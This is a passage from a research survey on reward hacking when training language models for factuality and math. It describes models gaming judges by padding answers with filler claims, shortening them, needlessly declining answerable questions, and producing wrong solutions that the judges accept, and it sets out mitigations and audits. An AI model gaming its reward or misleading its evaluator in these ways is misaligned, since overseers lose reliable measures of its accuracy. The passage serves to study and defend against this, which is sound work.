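A score reduces many properties of an answer to one number. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that very different answers can then receive the same score, and that training favours whichever is easiest to produce. In factuality training, which answers are easiest to produce depends on what the score does not measure.

Claim-counting scores usually don't measure relevance, so a model can raise its score by padding its answers with filler claims. Under FactGRPO's precision term, an answer with 8 of 10 claims supported scores 8/11, or 0.73. If the model adds 10 supported filler claims, the score rises to 18/21, or 0.86, although the two errors remain and the filler adds no information about the subject. The relevance term, with its published weight of 0.1, doesn't always prevent this. Even if the original answer wins the relevance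 comparison and the padded one loses, the padded answer scores higher, 0.86 against 0.83.

In an early run, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw their model pad an answer with correct facts that didn't address the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many facts about immigration law. Amatya and colleagues note that VeriScore also credits supported claims that repeat one another, so a model can raise its score by repeating itself.

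Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise it by writing less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues noticed that the more factual answer in a preference pair tends to be the shorter one, so DPO teaches the model to write shorter answers. They used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most about 10%, and their DPO model kept its level of detail.

Some scores leave out the questions a model declines. Developers often want a model to decline, so declining counts as hacking only if the model also declines questions it could have answered and the score doesn't reflect the lost answers, as happened with KnowRL's released model.

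A model can raise its score by padding its answers, shortening them or declining to answer, even when every verdict from the judge is correct. It can also raise its score by stating errors so persuasively that the judge accepts them. A judge that reads a whole answer with no evidence to consult is probably easiest to mislead this way, because it has to rely partly on how plausible the answer sounds. Splitting the answer into claims removes much of the surrounding tone, and retrieval gives the judge sources to check them against. The most detailed evidence on persuasive errors comes from mathematics.

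### Wrong solutions that convince the judge

Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Wang first trained both models to imitate 2,000 worked solutions. During reinforcement learning, each model generated eight solutions to each problem. A judge assessed each solution separately, with access to the problem but not the correct answer. The reward came from the judge's relative preference for "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution's final answer was right. Reinforcement learning used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, without a KL penalty.

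Haosen Wang tested 12 pairings of a trained model with a judge from the Qwen, Llama or OLMo family. For each pairing, Wang counted a solution as accepted if its score exceeded a threshold that initially let through 80% of correct solutions. The table gives results for the Qwen2.5 judges before training and after 150 steps, on 200 problems that were not used in training.

| Trained model | Judge | Share accepted | Share correct |
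|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| 0.5B | 3B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| 0.5B | 7B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| 1.5B | 3B | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| 1.5B | 7B | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

Training with the 3B judge made the smaller model's solutions much more acceptable to the judge, but about 16 fewer of the 200 were correct. Accuracy stayed flat with the 7B judge. None of the 12 pairings raised average accuracy by more than 0.04 at any point in training, which is close to the measurement error for 200 problems.

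Accuracy could have stayed flat because the training was too short to teach these models anything. To check, Haosen Wang repeated the training with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. On 500 problems, the 1.5B model gained 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judge's reward explains its earlier lack of progress. The 0.5B model gained 0.022 (−0.015 to 0.059), which is not a detectable improvement, so the control doesn't show that a better judge would have helped it. But the smaller model's accuracy hardly changed under true rewards, which suggests that the judges' rewards caused the large falls in accuracy.

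A developer watching this training could easily have missed the problem, because the share of correct solutions among the samples used for training rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings. For the 0.5B model with the 3B judge, it rose from 0.24 to 0.39. The table instead uses the solution the model produces when it always picks the most probable token. In the four pairings with early gains that were checked more closely, the random samples had mostly become more like this solution, which was correct no more often than before.

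The wrong solutions that the judges accepted looked like ordinary attempts. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly found 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the solution. An AI agent classified the first error in each of 220 sampled wrong solutions that had been accepted. In 127, the model had planned the calculation wrongly, and in 54 it had made an arithmetic slip. In the pairings examined for length, accepted wrong solutions were not longer than rejected ones, so the models had not just learned to write more.

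### Is it the judge or the gap?

To compare pairings, Haosen Wang measured the depth of exploitation. If the judge accepts a share $f_0$ of wrong solutions before training and $f$ later, the depth is

$$h=\frac{f-f_0}{1-f_0}$$

This measure is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong solution. Between steps 101 and 150, it averaged 0.98 for the 0.5B model with the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, 0.82 with the 3B judge and 0.37 with the 7B judge. Even the 7B judge became less reliable, with the share of wrong solutions it accepted rising from 16% to 47%.

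Better judges were exploited less deeply across the 12 pairings. A judge's quality here is how often it scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one before training. The rank correlation between quality and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Larger judges were exploited less deeply within each family, but size predicted depth poorly across families. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

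A competing explanation is that the gap in ability between the judge and the trained model determines how exploitable the judge is. Two planned comparisons suggest that this gap does not determine how quickly the judge is exploited. In one, the 0.5B model with the 3B judge had a wider gap than the 1.5B model with the 7B judge, yet it reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner.

But 12 pairings are too few to show which explanation is right. The gap depends on the judge's quality and the trained model's accuracy, and there were only two trained models, so the two explanations lead to similar predictions. The difference between their correlations with depth was −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. Only one judge was smaller than the model it trained, and it solved about as many problems as that model, so the experiment provides little evidence about clearly weaker judges. Each pairing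 also had only two to four runs.

Applying these results to factual claims is an inference, because the experiment contained no factual questions. A judge without evidence may be easier to mislead about facts than about mathematics, because it can recompute each step of a solution from the problem but can't work out a stranger's birthday. A judge that has the right article is better placed than any judge in this experiment, since the article serves much like an answer key. The trained model also has fewer ways to raise its reward on factual questions without misleading the judge, since practice can improve its mathematics but not its recall of facts it never learned.

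### Which flaw a model exploits first

A judge may have many flaws that training never finds. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose that a model first exploits the flaw that earns it the most rewards at the start. If the model writes $N$ answers per training step, produces a certain kind of bad answer with probability $p$, and the judge accepts that kind with probability $f$, the flaw's exposure is

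$$N\,p\,f$$

With 256 answers per step, a kind of wrong answer that the model produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. A second kind, which the model produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 40% of the time, is rewarded about 4.1 times per step. Training should therefore reinforce the second kind first, even though it fools the judge less often.

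The researchers tested this on mathematics with a 1.5B model and seven judges. The judges could compare each answer with the correct one, but some still accepted stock responses that contained no solution. The model exploited such flaws in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

The model almost never produced such responses by itself (19 of 174,760 answers), so the researchers added them at controlled rates to a short fine-tuning stage. Control runs without this step showed no exploitation. The result predicts which known flaw a model will exploit first, but not how often models develop such habits naturally.

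In Haosen Wang's experiment, by contrast, no such help was necessary, perhaps because the judge accepted many wrong solutions from the start. About three-quarters of the 0.5B model's sampled solutions were initially wrong, and the 3B judge accepted about 27% of those, so an estimated 13 of the 64 solutions in each early training step were accepted errors. Factual errors may be closer to this case, since models already produce plausible false claims without encouragement.

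Lyu and colleagues also found exploitation only on hard problems. Much of this is because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If the judge accepts just one of eight answers, that answer has an advantage of about 2.6, but if it accepts five of eight, each has an advantage of about 0.8. A bad answer that the judge accepts is therefore reinforced most when the model rarely earns a reward in any other way. This suggests that developers working on factual questions should look for hacking first on obscure subjects.

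### Limiting how far the model moves

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. In that case, the penalty has much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

A stronger KL penalty can still help, as it did against very short answers under the binary retrieval-augmented reward. But in the example at the start of this section, accuracy is highest at $\beta=0.5$, and a developer couldn't tell that from the reward, so choosing the coefficient requires another measure of accuracy. Neither of the 2026 mathematics experiments used a KL penalty, so they don't show how much one would have reduced the exploitation of current judges.

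### Making relevance a condition

The eleven-point rise in FactGRPO's win rate is direct evidence that a relevance term reduces padding. One model judged relevance during training and another judged the win rates, so the improvement was not specific to the training judge. The relevance term protected less against padding when the reward also gave more weight to detail.

The weakness comes partly from adding the terms together, which lets a model make up for lost relevance with more supported claims. A stricter design gives the other rewards only if the answer is relevant. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) use such a condition in *MEMENTO* to train a model that answers questions about whole books. They often saw reward hacking in early runs, so they first screen each answer for hedging, ambiguity, excessive length and special tokens. An answer that fails the screen gets no reward for being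 correct. The reported gains come from the whole training method, so they don't show how much the screen contributed.

Applying the same rule to relevance would give the padded answer no reward. It would also make each mistake by the relevance judge more harmful, and the filter that Amatya and colleagues audited often removed relevant claims. A developer could set a lenient condition that rejects only answers that clearly miss the question, and use the reward to make finer distinctions.

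### Testing with another judge

Evaluating with a separate judge can reveal reward hacking, though it doesn't prevent it. Zhang and colleagues trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge and evaluated with the much larger Qwen3-235B, so that exploiting the training judge would not inflate the results. However, the two judges are from the same model family, and related models tend to share errors.

Haosen Wang tested how well exploits carry over to another judge by showing a 3B Llama judge the wrong solutions that Qwen judges had accepted. Solutions that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, with depths of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two trained models. Solutions that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges partly fooled it, with depths of 0.07 to 0.36. This suggests that a stronger training judge leaves fewer exploits, but that the remaining ones are harder for another judge to detect.

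An evaluation judge can also share the bias that the trained model has learned to exploit. In the experiments with an added bonus, some hacked models scored about as well as before on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge was biased towards the same features.

### Auditing the judge before training

Standard accuracy figures don't show which wrong answers training will reinforce. The results of Lyu and colleagues suggest auditing both models. The developer would sample answers from the starting model, identify the kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepts, and multiply how often each kind occurs by how often the judge accepts it. These might include invented dates, claims about the wrong person of the same name, or claims for which the search found only loosely related pages.

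The audit has limits. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers already knew which 14 kinds of bad answer to look for. At the natural rate of 19 in 174,760, a sample of 4,000 answers would most likely have contained no answers of these kinds. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In four test runs, the judge accepted another kind of bad answer more readily, and in three of them that kind later replaced the first one.

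Fixing a single flaw in the judge may only lead the model to exploit another. When the researchers blocked the first kind of answer the model had used to exploit the judge, it began using a different kind 10 or 20 training steps later. An audit is more useful for choosing between judges, because researchers can use it before training to reject a judge that accepts many of the model's ordinary errors.

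### Checking answers by hand

People can find exploits that nobody anticipated if they check answers the model wrote after training. FactTune's human evaluation, for example, confirmed only part of the gain on medical questions. Its checkers counted correct and incorrect facts, which can expose persuasive errors but not filler claims. In a fuller check, they would also judge whether each claim answers the question and whether the model declined questions it used to answer correctly.

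The claims the judge accepted are the most useful to check, because the reward reinforces them. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, only 3% of VeriScore's acceptances were wrong. But most of the audited models had changed little from the untrained model, so the figure could be higher after long training against VeriScore.

A developer can detect a large rise in errors from a small sample. Suppose the developer checks 100 accepted claims, each from a different answer, and investigates if more than five are wrong. If the error rate is still 3%, there is about an 8% chance of a false alarm. If it has risen to 10%, there is about a 6% chance of missing the rise. At the speed of the fact-checkers in the FActScore study, checking 100 claims would take roughly half an hour, or longer if each concerns a different person. The developer can therefore repeat the check several times during training,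 and stop when the reward keeps rising but the share of accepted claims that are true begins to fall.
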